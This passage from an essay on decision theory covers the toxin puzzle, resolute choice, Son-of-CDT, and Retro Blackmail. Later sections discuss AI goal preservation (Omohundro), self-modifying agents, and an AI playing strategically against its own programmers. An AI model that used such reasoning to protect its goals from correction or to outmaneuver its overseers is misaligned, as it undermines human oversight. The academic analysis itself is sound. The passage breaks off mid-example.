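Kavka's main example is nuclear deterrence. In it, a nation can prevent an attack only by really intending to retaliate, because its enemy would probably discover a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people, and the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to do it. Kavka still thinks it can be right to form the intention. Most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, but this one also deters the enemy, and if it prevents the attack, the nation will never carry it out.

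Kavka then argues that a rational and morally good agent can't form this intention. To intend something rationally, an agent must be moved by what it sees as reasons for doing it. Here the agent's reasons all favor *having* the intention, and it sees no sufficient reason to retaliate. Pledging to retaliate is only an attempt to form the intention. The agent might succeed by corrupting itself, for example through re-education that leaves it caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka concludes that this could be the right thing to do. A defender who lacks credibility may hand control of the weapons to a vengeful deputy or an automatic machine, and Kavka regards the defender's altered future self as another such agent.

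In 1983 Kavka published a version with no moral complications, the toxin puzzle. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. You are free to change your mind once you have the money. The terms rule out hiring a hypnotist and methods like Schelling's, such as signing a contract that penalizes you for not drinking.

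| | You intended to drink | You did not intend to drink |
|---|---|---|
| You drink | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | A day's illness |
| You do not drink | $1,000,000 | Nothing |

The table has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the day's illness in place of the $1,000 that a one-boxer leaves behind. Whatever happened at midnight, drinking can only make you ill. Knowing this in advance, you expect not to drink, and Kavka holds that you can't intend to do something when you know you won't do it. A rational person therefore fails to earn a million dollars, even though earning it requires no suffering. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, who pays for an expected act, the billionaire pays for an intention, but the two are hard to separate if Kavka is right about intentions.

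In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis considers an argument that carrying out such an intention would not be irrational. To give yourself a real intention, you must give yourself a desire that would move you to carry it out, and once you had that desire, carrying out the intention would serve it. Lewis replies that the act would then be rational only in a minimal sense, because it would satisfy the implanted desire without serving your desires as a whole. A person who acquired a craving for the toxin could earn the million this way, but drinking it would still make her ill without serving most of what she cared about.

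### Gauthier's view of dispositions

David Gauthier, who wanted to show that it is rational to keep agreements, took the opposite view. He accepted that keeping an agreement can be worse for the person who keeps it. But he thought that a rational agent should have the dispositions that lead to the best results, and that acting on those dispositions is rational. The stranded driver would do best by being trustworthy, so on this view it is rational for him to pay when he gets home. Gauthier held that it is rational to drink the toxin for the same reason.

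Parfit (2001) tests this in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* with an example in which two people live on a desert island and neither can hide what they are disposed to do. The first tries to enslave the second by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The second makes himself ignore all threats, which is the only way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the second hands over a coconut. Gauthier's original view implies that it is rational for the second to refuse and be killed.

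Gauthier at first accepted this result. He later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made its life go better, so a disposition that turned out disastrous would no longer justify acting on it. Parfit changes the story to meet this requirement. The disposition saved the man's life some time ago, so acquiring it was a benefit overall, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Handing over the coconut would now bring him freedom as well as survival. It is hard to see why a past benefit should make it rational for him to refuse and die.

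Parfit suggests that Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it remains beneficial. This handles the coconut case but undermines Gauthier's defense of promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement, but once the other side has done its part and a breach would go unnoticed, they would do better to lose the disposition for a moment. In Newcomb's problem, a disposition to take one box has already had its full effect by the time the predictor fills the box, so this version of Gauthier's view would let the agent take both.

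Parfit also revises the robber case in response to Gauthier, who had argued that the drugged man's behavior was rational because it convinced the robber that threats were useless. In the new version, the robber recognizes the drug and knows what it does, so nothing the man does afterward makes any difference. The man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts still come from a disposition that benefits him, so Gauthier's view still counts them as rational.

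In an early argument, Gauthier claimed that we would be better off believing his theory of rationality than the ordinary self-interest theory. The self-interest theory therefore implies that we should believe his, and he concluded that his was true. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with an objection. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two are incompatible. If the self-interest theory is false, its recommendation doesn't support his. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality, and he agreed that the beliefs would stay false. So a reason to adopt a new decision theory is not evidence that the theory is correct.

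Gauthier also argued that anyone who accepts a policy of deterrence cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. Lewis answers that they can, because forming an intention and carrying it out are separate actions, and one can be right while the other is wrong. Parfit adds that the intention alone is enough for the policy to succeed, and that the act is an unwelcome side effect.

This argument is persuasive about deterrence, where a nation could form the intention and then relent at the last moment. It is less persuasive when the predictor is nearly perfect, because then almost nobody both has the disposition that leads the predictor to fill the box and then takes both boxes. Lewis can still say that the disposition and the act should be judged separately, but an agent is unlikely to have the disposition without also performing the act.

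### McClennen's resolute chooser

Parfit's examples damage Gauthier's position partly because they involve dispositions that bypass the agent's judgment or have become disastrous. Edward McClennen defended a narrower idea in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He distinguished three ways an agent can handle a plan it will later be tempted to abandon. A myopic agent adopts the plan and abandons it when the temptation comes. A sophisticated agent foresees this and either chooses a different plan or gives something up to bind itself. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and carries it out because it adopted it, even though nothing forces it to.

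McClennen illustrates the advantage with a game for two players. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row defects | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better by defecting whatever Row does, getting 4 instead of 3 if Row cooperates and 2 instead of 1 if Row defects. Row wants to cooperate only if Column will. If Row knows that Column will defect, Row defects too, and each gets 2. If both had cooperated, Row would have got 4 and Column 3. The result is the same whether they move at the same time or Row moves first.

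A sophisticated Column can do better by paying for a device that forces it to cooperate. Row will then cooperate too, so if the device costs 0.5, Column will end up with 2.5 instead of 2. Column should be willing to pay anything less than 1. A resolute Column gets the full 3 without a device, because it plans to cooperate and Row can tell that it will.

Once Row has cooperated, Column could defect and get 4. A causal theorist will say that it should, since Row's move is already settled. McClennen answers that if Column reasons this way and Row can tell, Column never gets the opportunity, and either gets 2 or pays for the device. He described his book as an argument for rationality as "a positive capacity, not a liability". He thought the standard theory made it a liability by forcing clear-headed agents to spend resources defending themselves against their own later choices.

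Resolute choice is easier to defend than ignoring the threat on the island. When Column carries out its plan, it still gets more than it would have without one. So does someone who drinks the toxin after receiving the million, or who leaves the $1,000 after planning to take only the full box. But when the islander keeps his coconut, the only result of his plan at that point is an explosion. An agent could reasonably stick to the first kind of plan but not the second.

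Even so, resoluteness has limits. It benefits Column only because Row can tell what Column will do. If Row were easily fooled, Column would do better to pretend to be resolute. The results also depend on how the agent chooses its plan. A resolute causal agent that made its plan after Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller had made her prediction could still buy a losing box, just as policy-CDT can. And an agent that first hears of Newcomb's problem when the boxes are in front of it has no earlier plan to carry out. Christopher Meacham's proposal, under which agents act as they *would* have bound themselves to act, is meant to cover this case.

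### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Gauthier and McClennen both defend their views by pointing out that agents who choose as they recommend end up better off. One-boxers make the same argument against causal decision theory. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis phrases it as a taunt, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" A two-boxer can see before choosing that people who choose like her nearly always leave with $1,000, while one-boxers leave with $1 million.

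Lewis takes his reply from *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978), which argues that a good predictor can arrange for irrational people to be rich. He suggests the word "pre-rewarded", because the money was in place before anyone chose. On this view, two-boxers never turned down a million dollars, since no million was there for them to take. Chloe, a two-boxer in *Riches and Rationality*, complains much as Joyce's Rachel does that the one-boxer had more money in front of her.

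It would help the causal theorist if one-boxers also had to admit that a predictor can make rational people poor. Lewis looked for an argument that they must, but found that the obvious one fails. Suppose the predictor instead announces that she will leave $1,000,000 exactly when she expects the agent to make the choice that is irrational according to evidential decision theory (EDT), whichever that is.

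- If that choice is taking one box, people who take one box nearly always find the million. EDT then recommends taking one box, so it isn't the irrational choice.
- If it is taking both boxes, people who take both nearly always find the million, and EDT recommends that.
- If the two choices are tied, neither is irrational, so she never leaves the million. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, and they aren't tied.

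The announcement contradicts itself in every case, because an evidential agent that knows which choice the predictor rewards will make that choice. Lewis therefore calls the dispute a standoff, in which causal theorists can consistently deny that the one-boxers' wealth proves anything and one-boxers can consistently say that it proves a good deal. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also argues that this wealth does not settle whether causal decision theory (CDT) is adequate.

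The result gives evidential agents less protection than it may seem to, because it concerns what they expect at the moment of choice. An evidential agent takes both boxes when they are transparent. The predictor foresees this, so the agent usually finds the large box empty, and it could have predicted as much before it looked. The taunt that one-boxers aim at CDT now applies to EDT. (Lewis's argument also leaves out predictors that punish a theory as such, since his predictor responds to a choice.)

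The philosopher Frank Arntzenius devised another case in which evidential agents end up poorer. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the bettor whether she is about to win or lose. If she hears "win", a Red Sox bet means $2 rather than $1. If she hears "lose", it means losing $1 rather than $2. An evidential agent therefore always backs the Red Sox, while in Arntzenius's account a causal agent always backs the Yankees. Their average results per game are:

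$$0.1 \times \$2 - 0.9 \times \$1 = -\$0.70 \quad \text{(evidential)}$$

$$0.9 \times \$1 - 0.1 \times \$2 = \$0.70 \quad \text{(causal)}$$

Price and Ahmed, in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain'cha rich?’*, reply that the example is subtly incoherent and averages over the wrong set of acts. Bettors who back the Red Sox do better than others who have heard the same forecast, but this comparison leaves out the fact that someone who always backs the Red Sox hears "lose" nine times out of ten. Evidential theorists who defend paying the stock-market blackmailer make a similar comparison, looking only at agents who have already received the message.

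"Who gets rich?" therefore has no neutral answer, because the answer depends on whether one compares agents who face the same box contents, agents who have the same information, or all agents of a certain type from the beginning. A causal theorist can acknowledge that the two-boxer went wrong somewhere without criticizing her choice. The reconciling position in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that someone who had time to cultivate a disposition to one-box, but neglected to, may have chosen well even if she prepared badly.

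### Spohn changes his mind

Wolfgang Spohn developed a version of causal decision theory in the 1970s and defended two-boxing for decades. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, he gives up two-boxing but keeps the causal theory. He had come to find the standard reply, that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, self-pitying, and writes that "this must be poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality."

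Philosophers usually represent the toxin puzzle with two separate causal chains, one from the billionaire's brain scan to the money and another from drinking to illness. In this picture, drinking has no effect on the scan, so the best choice is not to drink. Spohn says that this leaves out the decision. If the agent makes up its mind before midnight, its state of mind then causes both the result of the scan and the drinking the next day. The agent should therefore ask which decision has the best effects. Deciding to drink brings a great deal of money and a day's illness, so the agent should decide to drink, and then do so without reopening the question.

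Spohn compares this to two stories about smoking. The first is essentially the smoking lesion problem, with a gene in place of the lesion, and a person who has the desire to smoke may as well do so. In the second, the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking. A rational person would then want not to have the desire, and so would not smoke. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem resembles the second story. The predictor responds to the agent's commitment to taking one box, and that commitment later leads the agent to take one box, so no causation runs backward in time.

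This is more convincing for the toxin puzzle than for Newcomb's problem, because the billionaire explicitly asks for an early decision, while the agent in Newcomb's problem may not hear about the boxes until the predictor has finished. Spohn suggests that a rational agent was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this when it deliberates, just as people have beliefs about polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. He grants that this may be the weak part of his account.

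Lewis could accept most of Spohn's causal picture. He already agrees that forming an intention can be rational because of its effects, but he denies that the later act inherits this rationality. A causal graph that includes an early decision doesn't show that he is wrong. Spohn answers that being truly decided includes refusing to reconsider. This makes his agent much like McClennen's, and it raises the same question of whether it is rational for someone holding the glass, with the money already in the bank, to refuse to reconsider.

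### Testing acts or testing theories

Greene's (2018) *Success-First Decision Theories* offers an explanation of why the argument keeps ending in a standoff. Greene proposes treating decision theory as an experimental discipline, like medicine testing. The decision theorist varies one thing, holds fixed everything causally independent of it, and observes the results. These are thought experiments, whose outcomes follow from the description of each case.

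Greene uses a version of Newcomb's problem from James Joyce. On Monday, a psychologist stops you in the street and offers you $1,000. The previous Friday, he had deposited $1,000,000 in your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept. If an experiment varies your act, the deposit stays fixed because it doesn't depend on the act, so accepting always leaves you $1,000 richer. If an experiment instead varies your decision theory, the deposit can change, because the psychologist's prediction depends on your theory. People whose theory leads them to refuse usually have $1,000,000, and people whose theory leads them to accept usually have $1,000. Both experiments measure only causal effects, and each gives the same result even if the psychologist tells you about the deposit before you choose.

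On this account, one-boxers and two-boxers can agree about causation, probability and money, and disagree only about what to vary. Greene favors testing theories and calls those that do well "success-first". He finds a precedent in Schelling's coordination games. In one, two people who cannot communicate each say "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. They would match half the time by choosing at random, but a large majority of people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling concluded that the best rule players can find, "whatever its rationalization, is consequently a rational rule".

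What an agent should do depends on its beliefs, but its results depend on the world, so an agent with false beliefs may choose sensibly and do badly. Greene addresses this difficulty by describing the agent's beliefs in detail, imagining a situation in which they are accurate, and measuring how well the theory does there.

The forum essay *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* raises a more basic objection. It criticizes the "Eliezer-Gauthier methodology", its name for finding out which agents end up with the most money and inferring from that what is reasonable. If someone paid you every time you sincerely believed the conclusion of a fallacious argument, the argument would still be fallacious. This comparison is not quite fair to Greene, because a belief can be judged by whether it is true, whatever its rewards, whereas a choice is usually judged by how well it serves the agent's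 goals. But it does show that a reward for having a trait need not justify everything the trait leads to.

Greene's test avoids part of Parfit's case against Gauthier. It ranks decision theories, and a man who is out of his mind on a drug isn't following one, so the test doesn't count his behavior as rational. The desert island case is harder for the test. Suppose that agents whose theory requires them to ignore every threat do best on average, because other people rarely threaten them. The test then ranks that theory highest, even though it requires the islander to keep his coconut and die. A causal theorist can accept that this result gives the islander a good reason to have become someone who ignores threats, and still say that the islander should hand over the coconut.

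## What would an agent that reasons causally turn itself into?

There is a simple argument that a causal reasoner would stay as it is. An agent judges its options by what it wants now, and it is more likely to get that if its future self wants the same things and pursues them well. So changing itself looks like a mistake by its own standards. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued on these grounds that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved a formal version of the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*.

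### Agents with no reason to change

In their model, an agent and its environment take turns. At each step the agent picks an ordinary action and also picks the policy that will choose its next action, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do after any history. It can therefore rewrite itself at every step. What Everitt and colleagues call a "realistic" agent values an action *a* together with a new policy π′ as

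$$Q(a, \pi') = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u + \gamma V(\pi')\,\right]$$

Here *u* is what the agent gets from this step, γ is the discount factor for future value, and *V*(π′) is the value of following π′ from then on. The agent measures *u* and *V* by its current utility function.

The theorem is that if the agent's first policy is the best one by this formula, every policy it later installs will also be optimal by its original utility function. The agent might speed up its code, but it won't make a change that leads to worse results. Other kinds of agent lack this protection. An agent that scores the future by whatever utility function it will have at that time does best by adopting one that gives every outcome the maximum score. An agent that doesn't foresee how a new policy will affect its later actions may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a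 bug that lets it set its own utility permanently to 1. A realistic program doesn't use the bug, because a version of itself that gave every position a utility of 1 would win fewer games.

The proof assumes that what the agent observes depends only on its ordinary actions and earlier observations, not on which policies it has installed. Everitt and colleagues describe this as mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. A predictor that reads the agent's policy violates it. Suppose the agent installs a policy at noon, a perfect predictor reads it at one o'clock and fills box B based on what it predicts, and the agent follows the policy at two. Installing a one-boxing policy is worth $1,000,000 and installing a two-boxing policy is worth $1,000, so a realistic agent installs the one-boxing policy. At two o'clock the million is in the box, and taking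 both boxes would be worth $1,001,000 by the agent's original standard, but under the new policy it takes only one. The agent has deliberately installed a policy that will act suboptimally by that standard, which the theorem rules out when nobody reads the policy.

The theorem also covers only situations that the agent reaches. In a world without predictors, a policy could contain terrible instructions for situations that never come up and do no harm. But a blackmailer who can predict the agent's response to a threat may use that prediction to decide whether to make one, so the agent's policy for responding matters even if the threat never comes.

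The agent in this example wants money both before and after noon, so its goals don't change. Omohundro's argument can therefore be sound even if the agent has good reason to replace its decision theory.

### An agent about to be copied

Soares and Fallenstein use a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its exact copy to work out what a causal agent would change into. The agent cares only about its own payoff:

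| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Events happen in this order:

- At *t* = 1, the agent has a chance to modify itself.
- At *t* = 2, somebody copies it.
- At *t* = 3, the agent and the copy each have a chance to modify themselves.
- At *t* = 4, they play against each other without communicating.

Any change the agent makes to itself at *t* = 1 will carry over to the copy. If it remains a causal agent, both players will defect and it will get 1. If it adopts a rule of cooperating with its copy, both will cooperate and it will get 2. Because the modification causes this improvement, causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the modification.

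Now suppose the agent missed that opportunity and has reached *t* = 3. The copy is in another room, and nothing the agent does can affect it. If the agent assigns probability *p* to the copy cooperating, its expected payoffs are

$$EU(\text{cooperate}) = 2p$$

$$EU(\text{defect}) = 3p + (1-p) = 2p + 1$$

Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so the agent refuses to become a cooperator. The copy reasons the same way and also refuses, so each gets 1.

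An outside programmer who could edit only one of the two programs at *t* = 3 would be right to make it defect, because the edit wouldn't change the other program. CDT treats the agent's own decision at *t* = 3 like such an edit, but the agent's copy will make any change the agent makes.

Participants in the discussion under Nate Soares's forum essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* consider whether a causal agent could simply notice that the copy will do the same thing. One suggests removing the outcomes in which the two copies act differently, because they can't happen, and then applying CDT to the rest, which would lead the agent to cooperate. Others reply that this needs a rule for what to remove. If the agent is a deterministic program, only one outcome can happen, so removing every impossible outcome would leave it nothing to choose between. Another participant would draw the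 causal graph with a single decision that controls both players' moves, much as Spohn draws an early decision that causes both the prediction and the act. This also leads to cooperation, but it departs from standard CDT, which holds fixed whatever the agent's own physical act doesn't cause.

The same essay's discussion includes a game in which a causal agent makes the right choice. Two players can each give or keep a token. They get $200 each if both give and $100 each if both keep, and a player who keeps while the other gives earns $300. Soares offers to run any program against itself and to pay its author whatever the first of the two copies earns. A causal agent would pay $150 to enter, write a program that gives, and make a $50 profit. If the same agent were playing as one of the copies, it would keep its token and get $100.

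### The successor

The agent has the same preferences at *t* = 1 and *t* = 3, but CDT gives it opposite advice. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent's preferences determine which action is best only when combined with a way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. They call this combination an optimization target. A causal agent's target changes over time because, when it works out what would happen, it treats events it can no longer influence as fixed.

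At *t* = 1, the agent can foresee this drift and wants to stop it. The philosopher Simon Burgess described the same incentive in 2004 as a willingness to pay for precommitment. Skyrms had called theories with this feature "not self-recommending" in 1982. The agent's best move is to choose a whole policy by its causal effects from the present moment, and then keep to it:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_j P_t(o_j \mid do(\text{adopt } \pi \text{ at time } t))\, U(o_j)$$

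An agent that follows π\* from then on is following Son-of-CDT. It can be a different machine from its parent, as in Arbital's *Son of CDT*, where a causal agent writes the code for a new agent that it expects will face Newcomb's problem. Either way, the successor accounts for its influence on predictions and copies that are causally downstream of the switch, and treats everything else as fixed.

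Suppose a causal agent makes the switch at noon on Tuesday, and on Wednesday plays Newcomb's problem once with each of two equally accurate predictors. One scanned the agent on Monday and foresaw both the switch and the choice, while the other scanned it on Tuesday evening. The successor takes one box with Tuesday's predictor and gets $1,000,000, but takes both boxes with Monday's predictor and gets $1,000. The agent didn't adopt a rule of taking one box with Monday's predictor because the switch couldn't change Monday's scan, so at noon on Tuesday the rule looked like giving up $1,000 for nothing.

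The dividing line depends on what caused the prediction, not on when the box was filled. If Monday's predictor had waited until Wednesday to fill her box but still relied only on Monday's scan, the successor would have treated her the same way.

Son-of-CDT has no simple general formula beyond the maximization above, because the best policy depends on whom the agent expects to meet. If it expects the being with the alphabetical boxes, the policy will include an exception for alphabetical choice. If it expects to meet more people who punish commitments than who reward them, it will make fewer commitments.

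Unlike its parent, the successor doesn't tend to change its decision theory. At *t* = 3 it still evaluates its choices from the standpoint of *t* = 1, so it would turn down offers to become an ordinary causal agent again or to start taking one box from Monday's predictor. In the discussion of *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Soares says this worries him more than the original instability, because CDT changes into something still flawed and much less likely to change again.

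### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein point out that Son-of-CDT can also lose in problems that begin after it exists, because anyone who keeps a copy of the agent's original code can start one. In their Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher has the code of a wealthy artificial agent and can predict it perfectly. She can release a virus that will cost her and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. The agent knows all this. After she gets the code, but before she decides whether to release the virus, the agent has a chance to adopt a rule of never paying.

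A causal agent reasons that adopting the rule can't change the researcher's decision, because that decision depends on what a simulated agent with the original code does, and the real agent can't affect the simulation. Adopting the rule nonetheless seems obviously right, because if the agent were going to adopt it, the researcher would see this in the agent's original code and leave that code alone.

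| | Simulated agent adopts the rule, so no virus | Simulated agent stays as it is, so virus |
|---|---|---|
| Real agent adopts the rule | Loses nothing | Loses $150 million |
| Real agent stays as it is | Loses nothing | Pays $100 million |

The rule makes no difference in the left-hand column but costs an extra $50 million in the right-hand column, because there the agent will face the virus anyway and will have made itself unable to pay. The agent can't do better by adopting the rule and might do worse, so it stays as it is. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

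The agent may even pay to keep itself vulnerable. If it assigns probability *q* to the simulated agent staying as it is, the expected cost of adopting the rule is *q* × $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein say that *q* could consistently be 1, depending on how the agent draws its causal graph. In that case, if somebody is about to install the rule and will stop for $49 million, the agent expects to lose $150 million with the rule. It expects to lose $149 million if it pays to stop the installation and then pays the researcher, so it pays both. An agent whose original code would have led it to accept the rule loses nothing.

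A causal agent couldn't solve this by acting sooner. Even if it could adopt the rule before the researcher obtained its code, she would still be simulating an agent that starts from the original code, and the causal agent couldn't influence that simulation. Only the people who wrote the code could have fixed the problem by causal means.

A version of CDT that chooses whole policies instead of single acts still pays in Retro Blackmail, because it treats the simulated agent as independent. It does refuse to pay in the ordinary form of the blackmail, where the researcher's prediction depends on the policy being chosen. To avoid the loss in Retro Blackmail, the agent must assume, as functional decision theory (FDT) does, that the simulated agent will reach the same conclusion it does.

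Soares suggests a short story in which people hunt for the original code of a rogue AI so that they can trap it in this way. A commenter on his essay replies that the plan would fail, since a self-modifying causal agent doesn't change its behavior in response to what somebody does to a simulation of its old self. The commenter is right if the threat is to punish the real agent for what the simulation does. The causal agent ignores such a threat, although it may still be punished. In Retro Blackmail, however, the agent can stop the virus by paying the researcher, so it has a causal reason to pay.

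### Newcomb's Soda

Evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends its own replacement in some cases, including some without a predictor. In Newcomb's Soda, which Yudkowsky devised, an experimenter gives each subject either Chocolate Soda or Vanilla Soda at random. Each soda creates an unconscious desire for ice cream of the same flavor. Everyone who drinks Chocolate Soda later receives $1,000,000, while those who drink Vanilla Soda receive nothing for it. Without knowing which soda she drank, the subject then chooses an ice cream, and she gets $1,000 if she chooses vanilla. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose each flavor of ice cream had drunk the matching soda.

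When an evidential agent reaches the ice cream, it calculates:

$$0.9 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 900{,}000 \quad \text{(chocolate)}$$

$$0.1 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 101{,}000 \quad \text{(vanilla)}$$

It eats chocolate. But suppose it could have bound itself to a flavor before drinking anything. The experimenter assigns the sodas at random, so a commitment made at that point is not evidence about which one the agent will get:

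$$0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 500{,}000 \quad \text{(commit to chocolate)}$$

$$0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 501{,}000 \quad \text{(commit to vanilla)}$$

An evidential agent that expects to choose chocolate should therefore pay up to $1,000 beforehand to make itself eat vanilla. A causal agent doesn't need this commitment, because it would choose vanilla both beforehand and at the time of the choice.

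An evidential theorist might object that an agent which knows it follows EDT will eat chocolate whichever soda it drank, so its choice reveals nothing about the soda. Yudkowsky makes the desire unconscious so that the agent can't detect the soda's effect by introspection, but the case also requires the agent to believe that the soda can influence it as it influenced earlier subjects. An agent that was certain it chose by calculation alone could escape the problem. EDT would still be unstable, because the same agent would want to commit itself against the stock-market blackmail.

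As in that case, an evidential agent can still have reason to change its rule after a prediction is made, until it learns the result. In Retro Blackmail, it would adopt the protective rule if the virus had not yet appeared, because its decision to do so would be excellent evidence that the simulated agent does the same. EDT's successor is therefore exposed to fewer old predictions than Son-of-CDT, but it is still exposed to anything the agent had learned before it switched.

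### Is the causal agent inconsistent?

Causal theorists can explain why an agent that pays to prevent its own later choice is not being inconsistent. Becoming a cooperator at *t* = 1 causes two players to cooperate, but at *t* = 3 it causes only one to cooperate, so the agent can consistently want to do the first and not the second. This fits well with Schwarz's view in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* that an agent should treat its own later choices like somebody else's. At *t* = 1 the agent arranges how two future players will behave, and at *t* = 3 it is one of those players.

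Preferences that really are inconsistent over time look different. Yudkowsky uses an example based on the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. But the second pair of gambles is equivalent to a 34% chance of getting to play the first pair. Suppose a switch, initially set to the certain $2,400, determines which of the first pair such a person will play if she gets to play at all. Before finding out whether she can play, she'll pay a penny to set it to the $2,500 gamble. Once she learns that she can, she'll pay another penny to return it to its original setting.

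The causal agent's preferences don't reverse like this in Newcomb's problem, but Yudkowsky doesn't think that settles the matter. He proposes that the timing of a decision matters only if it changes what the agent gets. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor recognizes someone who committed to one box last week as easily as someone who chooses it on the spot, and both get $1,000,000. In Newcomb's Soda, people who eat vanilla get the same bonus no matter when they decided to eat it. An agent that pays to decide early in either case could have gotten the same result for free.

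Yudkowsky then compares the causal theorist's answer with one an evidential theorist could give. The evidential agent can say that committing to vanilla before drinking the soda is different *news* from choosing vanilla afterward, so it is consistent to want one but not the other. Causal theorists don't usually think this rescues EDT. He argues that if a difference in news doesn't excuse the evidential agent, a difference in causal relations shouldn't excuse the causal agent, given that the outcomes are the same.

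A causal theorist can resist the comparison because she thinks a choice should be judged by what it causes, not by the news it gives. Someone who commits early causes the million to be there, while someone who decides late only receives it. Yudkowsky anticipates this reply and does not claim that his outcome-based test is neutral between the two sides.

The causal theorist can therefore defend CDT against the charge of inconsistency, but the defense doesn't make the theory reflectively stable. Yudkowsky treats consistency and reflective stability as separate properties. An agent whose preferences reverse over time will always wish it had a different decision procedure, but an agent can have that wish without any reversal, as do the causal agent at *t* = 1 and an agent facing the alphabetical boxes.

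Yudkowsky also gave both problems to four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. Three said they would take one box, and all four finally chose vanilla, although one had said chocolate at first. He acknowledges that this is a very small sample. At the time of choice, neither CDT nor EDT recommends the combination of taking one box and eating vanilla, but both would recommend committing to it beforehand. People who already choose this way therefore have nothing to gain by binding themselves.

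### How much does the blind spot matter?

A causal theorist can accept the derivation of Son-of-CDT and still think its flaw matters little in practice. A participant in the discussion of *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* argues that CDT gets the right answer whenever nobody can read the agent's mind, and that mind reading is uncommon. Son-of-CDT is safer still, since it also responds well to anyone who reads its mind after the switch. To exploit it, a predictor must have known the agent well enough before the switch to predict what it would do if given the chance to change, and must act on that old knowledge. Hardly anyone has been predicted in that much detail, so a person who learns about Newcomb's problem today and firmly resolves to take one box has little to fear from predictions made earlier.

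Soares answers that people constantly leak information about how they decide. They judge one another's trustworthiness at a glance, and they can draw on their shared human nature to guess what others will do. Soares and Fallenstein add that prediction needn't be perfect to matter. They imagine an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers match the move they predict, then with the payoffs used above, the agent's average results are:

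$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.8 \quad \text{(cooperate)}$$

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.2 \quad \text{(defect)}$$

Cooperators do better whenever predictions are more than 75% accurate. This is a good reply to the claim that prediction is too rare to worry about, but it doesn't show that the blind spot matters. Programmers who keep observing the agent will learn about its new rule, and Son-of-CDT cooperates with them if their prediction depends on what they learned after the switch. The same is true of most human relationships, because people keep updating their opinions of each other.

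The blind spot is a more serious problem for software. A program's original code may sit unchanged in an archive for years, and anyone who obtains it can simulate the original program. Software can also be copied, and the copied agent loses at *t* = 3 even though nobody predicts anything. If thousands of agents shared a design and all switched only after they were copied, each could lose in the same way every time it dealt with another.

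Waiting makes the problem worse, because the successor will disregard any scan or copy of the agent made before the switch. If switching is easy, a causal agent that expects to meet predictors should therefore switch as soon as possible. An agent's designers can act even earlier. Soares and Fallenstein say that someone writing a program to play against its own copy shouldn't make it follow CDT. A causal designer should agree, since nobody can have read or copied a program that doesn't exist yet. But somebody could already have a good model of the designer.

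## Does an agent that acts as it would have committed still need to change itself?

An agent would have little reason to rewrite itself if it already acted, in every situation, as it would earlier have bound itself to act, because it would get the benefit of a commitment without having to make one. Several decision theories make acting this way their central rule, although they differ on what "earlier" means.

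### Paying after the rescue

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem based on his stranded driver. An agent is dying in the desert. A passing driver offers to take it to the city if it will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't enforce the deal, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether someone is lying. The agent values its life at $1,000,000.

Like the man in Parfit's story, a causal agent can't honestly promise to pay, because it knows it would have no reason to once it was safe. Neither can an evidential agent, since in the city paying would only be news that it is $1,000 poorer. The driver will probably leave both of them behind. If she is equally good at recognizing honest and dishonest promises, the expected losses are:

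$$0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}990 \quad \text{(would pay)}$$

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000 \quad \text{(would not pay)}$$

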